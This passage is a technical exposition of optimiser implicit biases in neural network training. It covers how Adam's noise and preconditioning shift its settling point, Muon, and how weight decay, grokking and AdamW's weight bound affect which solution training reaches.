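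A fixed positive preconditioner cannot create or remove stationary points, because the rescaled gradient is zero exactly where G is zero. But if many parameter settings fit the training data, the preconditioner can change which one the optimiser reaches. For instance, a linear model with one training example can have the loss ½(θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ − 1)². If both parameters start at zero, gradient descent ends at (0.8, 0.4), because the gradient is always proportional to (1, 0.5). Adam with a negligible ε moves both parameters equally and ends at (0.667, 0.667). Both solutions have zero training loss, but for the new input (0, 1), the gradient descent solution predicts 0.4 and the Adam solution predicts 0.667.

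### Noise in the numerator and the denominator

An example with a single parameter θ and loss ½(θ − x)² isolates the effect of noise. The data x are 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, so the mean, 0.1, minimises the expected loss. Preconditioning cannot rotate a one-parameter update, so any error in the final position must come from the noise.

At batch size one, the gradient is θ with probability 0.9 and θ − 1 with probability 0.1. SGD's average step is −η(θ − 0.1), which is zero at the minimiser, θ = 0.1. If β₁ and β₂ are zero and ε is negligible, Adam divides each gradient by its own magnitude and becomes sign descent. For any θ between 0 and 1, it moves down by η with probability 0.9 and up by η with probability 0.1, so its average step is −0.8η. It therefore goes to 0, the median of the data, and would do the same if the rare value were 1,000 instead of 1.

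If M is the loss on the rare value, M rises from 0.405 at the minimiser to 0.5 at the point where sign descent settles. This happens because, in general, a rare example may need a large gradient to balance many small ones, and normalisation removes much of the large gradient's size.

At the usual settings, Adam's memory is long enough to weaken this effect. A rare gradient then enters a denominator that already reflects many other gradients, but it still raises that denominator while it contributes to the numerator. An expansion for small fluctuations in v gives the size of the error. Let V be the variance of a minibatch gradient coordinate and T its third central moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. The average step in that coordinate is zero where the mean gradient is about

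kT/(2V), with k = (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁β₂).

The factor k measures how much the two running averages weight the same gradients. In the example, T = −0.072 and V = 0.09 at batch size one, so Adam settles near 0.1 − 0.4k. At batch size B, T scales as 1/B² and V as 1/B, so the error falls as 1/B. With β₁ = 0.9, the first-order estimates are as follows.

| β₂ | Settling point, batch size 1 | Settling point, batch size 32 |
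|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.086 | 0.0996 |
| 0.99 | 0.0963 | 0.0999 |
| 0.999 | 0.0996 | 0.09999 |

The estimate is least reliable in the top row at batch size one, where v fluctuates widely. Even so, the table shows that the error depends strongly on settings that practitioners usually choose for speed or stability.

### The Adam vector field

For SGD, the mean gradient determines the average step at each point. The corresponding quantity for Adam has to average over the whole history in its buffers. Hold θ fixed, draw an endless sequence of independent minibatch gradients g₀, g₁, g₂, … at that point, and compute

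f(θ) = E[ (1 − β₁) Σₖ β₁ᵏ gₖ / (ε + √((1 − β₂) Σₖ β₂ᵏ gₖ²)) ],

with all operations applied to each coordinate separately. Here ε stands outside the root. The average step is then about −ηf(θ) once the buffers have forgotten their starting values and if θ changes little over their memory.

In *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer*, Dereich and Jentzen (2024) introduced this function, with the opposite sign, as the Adam vector field. They proved that as the learning rate decays, Adam's path stays close to the solution of the differential equation dθ/dt = −f(θ). They also showed that for quadratic losses like the one in the example, with bounded data and large enough batches, Adam converges to a zero of f. This zero lies within a distance of order 1/B of the minimiser, which agrees with the expansion above.

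*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) extends this result beyond quadratic problems to smooth losses, for learning rates that decay slowly enough. If Adam converges, its limit must be a zero of f. A point where the mean gradient is zero can't be the limit unless f is also zero there.

At the minimiser of the 0-or-1 example, G = 0 but f is positive, so Adam's noise moves the parameters away in a consistent direction. Averaging minibatch gradients before the division would remove this bias, because the numerator would be zero at the minimiser.

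### The Adam symmetry theorem

The expansion suggests that the error disappears when the third moment is zero. The symmetry theorem of Dereich and colleagues gives an exact condition for a small class of problems, in which the loss is ‖θ − x‖² and x takes one of two values, v or w, which may be vectors. The theorem assumes that the draws are independent, ε is positive, and β₂ lies between β₁² and 1. It also assumes that the learning rates decrease to zero slowly enough for SGD to converge to the minimiser, such as rates proportional to n^(−0.5) after n steps.

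Under these conditions, Adam converges to the minimiser at every batch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed. If the data take only two values, symmetry means that each has probability ½. When the data are symmetric, the typical distance from the minimiser is at most a constant times the square root of the learning rate, the same rate as for SGD.

The "if" direction follows from symmetry. When θ is at the centre of a symmetric distribution, reflecting every past data point through θ reverses the sign of each gradient. This reverses the sign of the numerator but leaves the squared gradients in the denominator unchanged. The original and reflected histories are equally likely, so their contributions to f cancel. Dereich and colleagues prove convergence for any bounded symmetric distribution, not just two-valued ones.

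The "only if" direction is narrower. Its proof shows that Adam's distance from the minimiser does not go to zero for one-dimensional two-point data with batch size one. This does not imply that every asymmetric distribution displaces Adam in every model. In a distribution with many values, for example, different asymmetries could offset one another at a particular setting of β₁ and β₂.

Still, there is little reason to expect per-example gradients in a neural network to be exactly symmetric. For instance, the gradient of a weight that responds to a rare word will be near zero for most examples and large for a few. By the theorem, decaying the learning rate η to zero does not necessarily remove the resulting error, because f does not depend on η.

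### How large the error can be

A second theorem in the same work bounds the error for any twice-differentiable loss with bounded data whose average is strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. If Adam's parameters stay bounded, their typical distance from the minimiser after n steps is at most

C(1 − β₂)/B + C′√ηₙ

for large enough batches, where ηₙ is the learning rate at step n. For smaller batches, the factor 1 − β₂ drops out of the first term. SGD has a bound of the same form without that term.

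Dereich and colleagues use this formula to estimate when the extra error matters. With B = 32 and β₂ = 0.95, the first expression is 1/640, leaving out the constant. It exceeds √ηₙ only if the learning rate is below 1/409,600, or about 0.0000024. Of the language models they list, GPT-3 ended training at 0.000006 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.0000073, about 2.5 and 3 times this threshold. But the comparison leaves out both constants, which depend on the problem, and large language models use much larger batches than 32. Multiplying the batch size by ten lowers the threshold by a factor of 100.

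The comparison also does not distinguish random error from systematic error. Averaging the parameters over time or over several runs would reduce their spread of order √ηₙ around the point where they settle, but would not reduce the displacement of that point.

The simulations use one-dimensional problems with the minimiser at zero, a learning rate of n^(−0.99) and up to three million steps. In one asymmetric case, the data are −1 with probability 1/11 and 0.1 with probability 10/11, almost a scaled mirror image of the 0-or-1 example. The researchers compared Adam's position after 600,000 steps with the zero of the vector field, varying the batch size B from 1 to 6 and β₂ from about 0.94 to 0.998. They report that the results strongly suggest that the error falls in proportion to 1/B and 1 − β₂, and therefore that the bound has the right form.

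They also repeated the comparison with skewed versions of the normal distribution, which extends the numerical evidence from the theorem's two-point data to continuous data. The comparison still uses a one-dimensional quadratic, so it does not measure how far the same bias moves a neural network.

### Why Adam can still converge

These results seem to contradict *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest expected gradient norm reached during training falls to a limit set by the noise, if β₂ is large enough for the problem and β₁ is below √β₂. Their theorem allows non-convex losses and uses a learning rate that falls as one over the square root of the number of epochs.

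That limit is zero under the strong growth condition, which requires every minibatch gradient to be zero wherever the mean gradient is zero. A network that fits every training example exactly can satisfy this condition. Without this condition, the theorem guarantees only that Adam reaches a neighbourhood of the stationary points, and the neighbourhood shrinks as β₂ approaches 1.

The 0-or-1 example falls into the second case, because at θ = 0.1 the mean gradient is zero but the individual gradients are 0.1 and −0.9. The displaced settling point is therefore compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem. The strong growth condition helps because the vector field f is zero wherever every minibatch gradient is zero, however asymmetric the gradients are elsewhere.

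Zhang and colleagues observed Adam settling near a solution rather than at it, even with decaying learning rates, and suggested that the effective step η/√v might not decay. In the 0-or-1 example, however, v stays near 0.09, so the steps shrink to zero as η decays. The average direction of those steps keeps Adam away from the minimiser.

Their work also accounts for an older negative result. In 2018, Reddi and colleagues showed that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, Adam fails to converge to the best solution on some convex problem. Reddi and colleagues choose the problem after fixing β₁ and β₂, whereas practitioners tune them for a given problem.

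Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with 20 minibatch losses. For parameter values above −1, one loss has slope 20 and the other 19 have slope −1. The summed slope is 1, so the parameter should decrease towards the minimum at −2. Sign descent instead increases it by 0.9η per step on average, because 19 of the 20 gradients are negative. They prove that Adam diverges to infinity on this function for a range of small β₂. Since every minibatch gradient vanishes at −2, the function also satisfies the strong growth condition, and Adam converges on it when β₂ is large enough.

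In a grid of 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂, the error on this type of constructed function was about 70 times as high in the bad region as in the good region. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the training loss was only about 1.4 times as high in the bad region. The problem is therefore much less severe in ordinary networks than on the constructed function.

The guarantee at large β₂ is also limited in practice. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, with n minibatches per epoch, their sufficient condition requires 1 − β₂ to be of order 1/n³. For 1,000 minibatches, that is about 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻³ at the default β₂ = 0.999. They say the condition is possibly far from necessary, so failing it does not imply that Adam will diverge.

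### Full-batch Adam and the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient

Even without noise, Adam's memory adds a correction to the rotated step. We can derive it with the method Cattaneo and Shigida used to find the gradient penalty for momentum, which replaces past gradients with predictions from the current one. Under full-batch Adam, the parameters j steps ago were near θ + jηs, where s is the current rescaled gradient, so the gradient at that step was about G + jηHs.

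The product Hs is itself a gradient. It equals the gradient of

‖G‖₁,ε = Σᵢ √(Gᵢ² + ε),

a smoothed version of the ℓ₁ norm, which earlier appeared as the rate at which Adam descends. Putting the predicted gradients into both running averages changes coordinate i of the step from −ηGᵢ/√(Gᵢ² + ε) to

−η [Gᵢ + ηcᵢ ∂ᵢ‖G‖₁,ε] / √(Gᵢ² + ε),

where

cᵢ = β₁/(1 − β₁) − (β₂/(1 − β₂)) · Gᵢ²/(Gᵢ² + ε).

A positive cᵢ acts like a penalty on the gradient norm, as momentum does under SGD, while a negative cᵢ acts like a bonus for larger gradients. The first part of cᵢ comes from old gradients in the numerator of the update, and the second from old squared gradients in the denominator. If the gradient in a coordinate has been shrinking, the denominator still includes its larger past values, which shortens the current step.

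| β₁ | β₂ | cᵢ when Gᵢ² is far above ε | cᵢ when Gᵢ² is far below ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −10 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | −990 | 9 |

When ε is negligible and β₂ exceeds β₁, as it nearly always does in practice, full-batch Adam is biased towards larger gradients and usually sharper regions. Momentum produces the opposite bias under SGD.

The coefficient of −990 is unreliable as a prediction at common learning rates because the expansion requires the gradients to change little over the denominator's averaging window, which is about 1,000 steps at β₂ = 0.999. At η = 0.001, each parameter could move by about 1 in that time. The sign of the correction is more credible than its size, but the sign can change once training reaches the edge of stability, where Adam also counteracts rising curvature.

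Minibatch noise also changes the effect of β₂. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida find that raising β₂ strengthens the preference for sharper regions when batches are large, as in the table, but weakens it when they are small. The full-batch formula cannot capture this reversal because its denominator contains only the mean gradient, while in small batches most of the squared gradient comes from noise.

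### Label noise and the diagonal of the Hessian

Over longer runs with gradient noise, Adam can move toward lower curvature. Under SGD, label noise pushed the parameters along the minimiser manifold toward a smaller Hessian trace, tr(H). For Adam, Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, prove that the corresponding quantity is

tr(Diag(H)^½) = Σᵢ √hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Hessian and ε is negligible.

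The square root comes from the preconditioner. On the manifold, label noise of variance τ² has covariance αH, with α = τ²/B. Adam's denominators settle at √(αhᵢ), so the parameters fluctuate less in coordinates with a large hᵢ. Their variance in coordinate i is about (η/2)√(α/hᵢ), whereas under SGD it is ηα/2 in every curved direction. The fluctuations push the parameters toward lower curvature in proportion to this variance, so the push is against a sum of the gradients ∇hᵢ with weights proportional to 1/√hᵢ. Since the gradient of √hᵢ is ∇hᵢ/(2√hᵢ), the push reduces the sum of the square roots.

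Adam then divides the push by its denominators. Per unit of training time, the resulting velocity is

−(η/2) Diag(H)^(−½) ∇ Σᵢ √hᵢ,

projected onto the manifold. The noise strength α has cancelled. Averaging 256 independent label errors per step slowed the drift under SGD by a factor of 256, but under Adam it should make no difference once the denominators have adapted, as long as they remain well above ε. A larger batch is thus a less reliable way to suppress this drift under Adam than under SGD.

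Adam's measure favours curvature concentrated in few coordinates. Suppose the Hessian has diagonal entries (4, 0) at one minimiser and (1.5, 1.5) at another. SGD favours the second because its trace is smaller (3 rather than 4). Adam favours the first because the sum of the square roots of its entries is smaller (2 rather than about 2.45).

In the earlier linear predictor with weights w = u² − v², this favours sparse solutions. With inputs of unit variance, the diagonal entries of H are 4u² and 4v². For given weights, the minimum trace is 4Σ|w|, and the minimum sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries is 2Σ√|w|. For the same Σ|w|, the second minimum is higher for many small weights than for a few large ones. For example, Σ|w| is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), but Σ√|w| is 1 for the first and about 1.41 for the second.

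Li and colleagues tested this on sparse linear regression, where Adam recovered the true weights from less data than SGD needed. They also found that Adam did not outperform SGD in deep matrix factorisation, where a good solution has low rank. A low-rank matrix need not have many zero entries, so a preference for sparsity in individual coordinates does not necessarily help. Whether Adam's bias improves generalisation depends on how the parameters represent the problem.

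The theorem describes the parameters' motion for about 1/η² steps after they come close to the manifold. It covers a broad class of adaptive optimisers. Within its limits, momentum does not change the bias, as in the results for SGD. The theorem assumes that 1 − β₂ shrinks in proportion to η², so that the preconditioner changes as slowly as the parameters drift. At η = 0.001 and β₂ = 0.999, the constant of proportionality would be 1,000. The proven bound on the approximation error shrinks only as η^¼, apart from logarithmic factors, and η^¼ is still about 0.18 at η = 0.001.

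These assumptions also explain why the result does not conflict with full-batch Adam's bias toward large gradients. The ℓ₁ correction describes roughly the first 1/η steps, when the mean gradient is still substantial. On the minimiser manifold, the mean gradient is zero and the drift comes from noise, which the full-batch analysis leaves out. A single run could therefore move toward sharper regions early and toward a lower sum of square roots later.

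### Dependence on the coordinate system

The diagonal of a matrix depends on the coordinates, so the minimisers that Adam favours do too. Li and colleagues illustrate their result with a model whose minimisers form an ellipse tilted by 45 degrees to the parameter axes. The loss is

½((x + y)²/(2a²) + (y − x)²/(2b²) − 1 − δ)²,

where δ is label noise of ±0.5. They found that SGD moved to the flattest points, at the ends of the long axis, whereas Adam moved to points closer to the coordinate axes.

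The formulas for the two biases show why. With a = 2 and b = 1, one end of the long axis is at (1.41, 1.41), where tr(H) has its minimum of 1. The sum of square roots is lower at (0.95, 1.58), where tr(H) is 1.6 but the loss has no curvature along x.

The parameters p = (x + y)/√2 and q = (y − x)/√2 describe the same ellipse in rotated coordinate axes. This changes neither the loss nor the noise, and SGD still goes to the ends of the ellipse's long axis. For Adam, the ends of both the long and short axes are now local minima of Σᵢ √hᵢ. Depending on where it starts, Adam can now drift to the flattest minimisers, at the ends of the long axis, or to the sharpest ones, at the ends of the short axis, where tr(H) is 4.

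Ordinary networks have a similar freedom in their parameters. If a model uses a matrix W only through a product UVᵀ, rotating the columns of both factors by the same orthogonal matrix R leaves the model unchanged, because (UR)(VR)ᵀ = UVᵀ. The query and key matrices in a basic attention layer combine in this way. Under gradient descent, rotating the starting factors rotates every later pair in the same way, so the rotated and unrotated runs have the same product at every step. Adam generally doesn't preserve this symmetry, because it divides each entry's update by that entry's own gradient size, and a rotation mixes the entries.

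The dot product of two vectors shows the difference. Let the prediction be u·v and the target 1, and start with u = v = (0.5, 0), which gives a prediction of 0.25. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives u = v = (0.354, 0.354) and the same initial prediction. After one step with η = 0.1, the predictions are as follows.

| Optimiser | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.289 | 0.289 |
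| Adam | 0.360 | 0.411 |
| Muon | 0.360 | 0.360 |

In the original coordinates, only one entry of each vector has a gradient, so Adam changes the vector's length by η. In the rotated coordinates, both entries move by η, so the length changes by √2 η. Under Adam, two networks that start out computing the same function can therefore learn different functions from the same data.

Adam is less sensitive than SGD to rescaling individual parameters, but more sensitive to rotating the coordinates. If a weight w is rewritten as 10u, an SGD step in u moves w a hundred times as far as before. Adam's step in u does not grow with the gradient, so it moves w only ten times as far.

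### Muon

The third row of the table shows Muon (momentum orthogonalised by Newton–Schulz), an optimiser for weight matrices. A matrix of averaged gradients has perpendicular input directions paired with perpendicular output directions, and a singular value gives the matrix's strength along each pair. Muon keeps the directions and sets the non-zero singular values to approximately 1. In the example, each vector is a matrix with a single row, so Muon normalises its length.

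Muon also turns the step away from the mean gradient. If a gradient matrix G has singular values 1 and 0.01, Muon's update gives both directions equal strength and lies about 44 degrees from −G, as Adam's did for a vector with those entries. But rotating the rows or columns of the weight matrix rotates Muon's update in the same way, so Muon preserves the symmetry between U and V, which Adam generally breaks.

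*Modular Duality in Deep Learning* treats Adam and Muon as steepest descent under different norms. Without memory or noise, Adam takes the steepest step under a limit on the largest change in any parameter. Muon instead limits the largest singular value of the change in a matrix. The main difference is that Adam's limit, unlike Muon's, depends on the coordinates in which the parameters are stored.

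Muon respects rotations, but asymmetric noise still causes an error because orthogonalisation is also nonlinear. On a 1 × 1 matrix, Muon reduces to the sign of the averaged gradient. In the 0-or-1 example, it settles near the median of an exponential average of the data, which is about 0.091 with a momentum coefficient of 0.9 and 0.095 with 0.95. Muon averages before it applies the nonlinear operation, so longer momentum makes the average more symmetric and reduces the error. This toy case gives no estimate of the bias in a large weight matrix.

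Models trained with Muon also use Adam-style updates for some parameters. Dereich and colleagues surveyed prominent language models and found that every developer that disclosed its pre-training optimiser had used a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Those using Muon still trained the bias terms with AdamW. The zeros of the Adam vector field therefore remain relevant for those terms, even when Muon updates the matrices.

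## Weight decay

Minibatch noise, momentum and preconditioning all act on gradients of the training loss. Weight decay adds a term that contains no gradient, −ηλθ, which moves every weight toward zero by a fraction ηλ of its current value. Given the current weights, this term is the same for every batch the optimiser might draw, so the motion it causes is systematic at every step.

To first order, decay changes an unmonitored objective M by

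−ηλ ∇M·θ

per step. The product ∇M·θ is the rate at which M changes when all the weights grow in the same proportion. Decay therefore lowers M if larger weights would raise it, and raises M if larger weights would lower it.

A systematic pull does not always carry the weights far, because the training loss can resist it. Along a direction with curvature h and a minimum at θ*, SGD with decay settles at

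θ = θ* · h/(h + λ).

With λ = 0.001, the weight keeps 99.9% of θ* if h = 1, half of it if h = 0.001, and 1% if h = 0.00001. Decay hardly changes the weights along sharply curved directions but shrinks them nearly to zero along flat ones, even if M depends on those directions.

### Coupled and decoupled decay

Weight decay has two forms. The coupled form, or L₂ regularisation, adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, so the optimiser processes λθ as part of the gradient. The decoupled form, which AdamW uses, subtracts ηλθ from the weights directly.

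Under plain SGD, coupled and decoupled weight decay give the same update. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) prove in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that no penalty strength makes the coupled form reproduce the decoupled one when a preconditioner rescales some directions more than others.

Coupled and decoupled decay differ under Adam because Adam divides the coupled penalty's gradient by the same denominator as the loss gradient. Suppose two weights equal 1, their typical gradients are 1 and 0.01, and λ = 0.001. Decoupled decay shrinks both weights by 0.001η per step. Coupled decay shrinks the first by about 0.001η and the second by about 0.1η, so it acts mainly on weights with small gradients.

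If Adam's denominators stayed fixed at values sᵢ, decoupled decay would be equivalent to adding the penalty

(λ/2) Σᵢ sᵢθᵢ²

to the loss. Measured this way, AdamW penalises weights with large gradients more heavily. The denominators change during training, however, so AdamW does not descend any fixed penalised loss of this form.

The two forms differ most for a weight that receives no gradient from the training loss. Under coupled decay, the penalty then supplies the only gradient. Once earlier gradients have faded from Adam's averages, Adam divides the penalty gradient by its own size, so the strength λ cancels as long as ε is negligible. At η = 0.0003, a weight of 0.03 then starts to shrink by about 1% per step. Under AdamW with λ = 0.1, the same weight shrinks by 0.003% per step.

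Loshchilov and Hutter found that decoupling reduced Adam's test error on image datasets by about 15% in relative terms. Their formula omits the factor η from the decay term, so their values of λ are not comparable with the ones here.

### Weights that no longer receive gradient

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical value of λ for training large language models. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay then multiplies a weight that receives no gradient by 0.99997 at each step.

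| Steps without gradient | Share of the weight that remains |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 23,000 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 22% |
| 100,000 | 5% |

Suppose a model learns two languages and then trains on only one of them for 100,000 steps. If some weights serve only the other language and receive no gradient, weight decay shrinks them to 5% of their former values. A signal that passes through two layers of such weights falls to about 0.25%. This does not change the training loss, because these weights no longer affect it. The model therefore loses its ability in the other language even though no training example produces a gradient against it.

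A real network would probably lose less. Most weights serve several abilities, so the remaining data still provide some gradient. Normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's activations to a standard size, can undo uniform shrinkage. Learning rates also usually fall during a run, which slows the decay. The illustration fits best where the gradient is exactly zero, as it is for the input vector of a word that has disappeared from the data, provided the model does not reuse this vector in its output layer.

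Under AdamW, even tiny random gradients produce steps of ordinary size, because Adam rescales them. The weight's original value still shrinks as in the table, but the noise adds a random value whose typical size approaches √(η/(2λ)), or about 0.039 at these settings. A weight that started at 0.04 could therefore have about the same magnitude after 100,000 steps even though only 5% of its original value remained, so monitoring weight magnitudes would not reveal the decay.

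### Norm reduction on the minimiser manifold

Decay also acts without opposition along a minimiser manifold. Near the manifold, the pull −λθ has a part that points across it and a part that points along it. The training loss balances the first part once the weights have moved a small distance, proportional to λ, off the manifold. Nothing balances the second part, so the weights follow

dθ/dt = −λPθ,

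where P projects onto the directions along the manifold. This path reduces the norm of the weights as steeply as possible without leaving the manifold.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proves two results that support this description for squared-error loss and gradient flow. First, if the weights start at zero loss, a small enough λ keeps them within any chosen distance of the zero-loss set. Second, the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to the set as the weights approach it. In a region with no singular points, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and any direction along the set is at most a constant times the distance to the set. The loss therefore keeps the weights near the set, and decay drives their motion along it.

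*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) independently proves a result for the whole path. As λ goes to zero, the weights first follow ordinary gradient flow to the manifold. After a time of order 1/λ, or 1/(ηλ) steps, they start to drift along it toward a lower norm. The proof requires a smooth loss, a smooth manifold of local minima, and a path that would stay bounded without decay. The boundedness condition excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, because without decay their weights would grow forever.

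This drift needs no randomness, unlike the drift from label noise on the same kind of manifold. In the earlier model with loss ½(uv − 1)², weight decay shrinks the imbalance u² − v² by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the imbalance halves in about 3,500 steps, compared with 280 under label noise. Both processes lead to u = v = 1, which has the lowest norm and sharpness in this model.

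Musat illustrates the theory with three-number addition. A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and trains on one example, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, so the minimisers form a plane. From four starting points, the weights moved to the plane and then went straight to its minimum-norm point, (1, 1, 1), where the model adds any three numbers correctly.

For example, suppose the weights reach the plane at (3, 0, 0), with η = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and a loss of half the squared error. Their distance from (1, 1, 1) then halves about every 690 steps.

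| Steps on the plane | Weights | Prediction for 1 + 1 + 1 | Prediction for 2 + 1 + 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| 690 | (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 4.5 |
| 1,390 | (1.5, 0.75, 0.75) | 3 | 3.75 |
| Limit | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The table leaves out a small offset, since decay holds the training prediction about 0.01 below 3.

Decay leads to the right rule here because addition gives all three numbers equal weight. If the correct rule had been 3x₁, the training loss would have looked the same, but the starting weights (3, 0, 0) would have been correct and decay would have made the predictions worse.

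### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs well on test data only much later. A standard example is modular addition, where the network learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number.

Musat trained small two-layer networks on this task with squared-error loss and weight decay, and compared each parameter update with an estimate of the direction that reduces the norm fastest along the zero-loss set. The two directions agreed most closely while the test loss was falling. This supports the theory but does not establish that norm reduction caused the improvement.

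In a second experiment, Musat isolated the effect more directly by replacing ordinary training with a simulation. The second layer always took the smallest weights that fitted the training data exactly, while the first layer followed a formula for reducing the combined norm of both layers. The network had 512 hidden units, and the task was addition modulo 37, with 70% of the number pairs in the training set.

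The training loss was exactly zero throughout. In five runs from different random initializations, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. The first layer also developed the circular arrangement of numbers that researchers have found in ordinary networks trained on this task.

In this network, norm reduction alone can raise test accuracy from chance to perfect while the training loss stays flat. The evidence is strong for the simulated process but weaker for practical training, because the formula assumes a two-layer network, squared error, weight decay approaching zero and a second layer that adapts instantly. Musat's theory does not cover cross-entropy loss.

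Researchers disagree about how far decay explains grokking in general. Boursier and colleagues note that classifiers can grok without decay, though earlier work found that the transition then tends to be later and less sharp. They know of no regression example of grokking without decay. They stress that their theorem concerns only optimisation and does not by itself imply a lower test loss. Explaining grokking also requires assuming that solutions with smaller weights generalise better, which is often true but was not in the 3x₁ example.

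*A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) addresses this gap for a broad class of networks trained with squared error, weight decay and finite steps. It bounds the error on new data by the sum of three terms, which come from the data sample, imperfect fitting, and how much the learned function varies between nearby inputs. Generalisation comes late when the fitting error becomes small before the variation does.

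Their sufficient condition for this delay requires the network to stay near the global minimisers for long enough. It also requires that multiplying the weights by a factor multiplies the outputs by approximately a power of that factor, which lets weight decay reduce the variation.

### AdamW's bound on the largest weight

The norm-reduction theorems describe gradient flow on a loss with an L₂ penalty. For AdamW, Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove a different result. If full-batch AdamW converges, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the original loss L subject to

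|θᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight.

From the limit, no small move within this box lowers the loss to first order. If L is convex, the limit minimizes L over the box. The theorem requires β₁ ≤ β₂ and non-increasing learning rates with an infinite sum.

Sign descent, the version of Adam without memory, shows where the box comes from. With decoupled decay, its update is

θ → (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλ · (−sign(G)/λ).

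Each step therefore moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way toward a corner of the box, where every coordinate is 1/λ or −1/λ. Weights inside the box stay there, and weights outside move toward it. A weight whose gradient never changes sign ends up at the boundary.

For a single weight with loss ½(θ − θ*)² and λ = 0.1, the two forms of decay lead full-batch Adam to different places.

| Minimum of the training loss, θ* | Coupled decay | Decoupled decay (AdamW) |
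|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.55 | 5 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 10 |

Decoupled decay does not displace a minimum inside the box, where every parameter has |θ| below 1/λ. Adam can turn a persistent gradient, however small, into a step of about η, which exceeds the decay step ηλ|θ| everywhere inside the box.

Minibatch noise weakens this protection because it enlarges Adam's denominator without enlarging the mean gradient. If the gradient noise in the first row had a standard deviation of 1, AdamW would settle near 4.5 instead of 5. Xie and Li likewise expect weights not to reach the bound when the noise is large. At λ = 0.1 the bound is 10, about 250 times the typical weight size of 0.039 at which noise and decay balanced in the earlier example. The bound is therefore unlikely to restrict such weights.

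Xie and Li tested the bound on a small two-layer transformer trained on Penn Treebank text with full batches. They set λ to 1 and 2, so the bounds were 1 and 0.5. The largest weight kept growing under Adam without decay, but AdamW held it to the predicted bound, both when β₁ and β₂ were equal and when they were 0.9 and 0.95. Results were similar with batches of half the dataset.

At the default β₂ = 0.999, the largest weight exceeded the bound. Under their theory, weights stay near or below the bound during training only if ηλ is much smaller than 1 − β₂ or if β₁ and β₂ are close. Here ηλ was at least 0.003, which is larger than 1 − β₂ = 0.001. The settings in the earlier worked example satisfy the first condition, since ηλ is 0.00003.

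The theorem also does not predict which solution AdamW reaches when a whole manifold of minimisers lies inside the box, because every point on the manifold satisfies the first-order conditions. It also does not predict whether decay reduces the norm along the manifold the way decay does under gradient flow.

### Rotational equilibrium

In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying some weight vectors by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged, so the loss gradient for such a vector is always perpendicular to it. Weight decay shortens the vector without turning it. Its contribution to the update is therefore perpendicular to the gradient and has no direct effect on the network's predictions. It does affect them indirectly, because a step of a given length turns a shorter vector further.

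Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate how fast these vectors turn when noise dominates the gradient. For a vector w with C entries under AdamW, each new gradient eventually adds about η²C to the squared length, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step. The two balance at

‖w‖ = √(ηC/(2λ)).

Momentum averages the noise, so the typical step has length η√(C(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)). Dividing this by ‖w‖ gives the average rotation per step in radians:

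√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)).

With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, each vector turns by about a tenth of a degree per step. This rate doesn't depend on the vector's number of entries or the size of its gradients, so all such vectors turn at the same average rate. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium. Under SGD with momentum and coupled decay, the rate is √(2ηλ/(1 + β)) and also doesn't depend on gradient size. Under Adam with coupled decay, the rate depends on gradient size and can differ between layers.

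The same calculation shows how long a direction lasts if the gradient contains only noise. Once the vector's length has settled, the expected cosine between its current and original directions falls to about e^(−ηλT) after T steps. At the settings above, it is 0.05 after 100,000 steps, so the two directions are almost perpendicular. Normalisation protects such a vector from the effect of shrinking, but noise can still erase its old direction at a rate set by weight decay. A persistent training signal would slow or prevent this, but an ability that the data no longer exercise would have no such signal.

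Without decay, the weight vector keeps growing and turns more and more slowly, as if the learning rate were falling. Changing λ therefore changes how quickly training rotates the weights, both in absolute terms and relative to the updates of parameters that practitioners usually exempt from decay, such as biases. Doubling λ and halving η leaves the equilibrium rotation unchanged but halves the typical AdamW step for a bias. When Kosson and colleagues varied η and λ with their product fixed, the accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 still varied considerably.

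In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SGD and a modified 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained with AdamW, the measured rotation converged to the prediction in all layers where the length of each neuron's weight vector did not matter. The GPT-2 had been modified so that this length did not matter. In an unmodified GPT-2, where it does matter, the measured rotation was still often close to the prediction.

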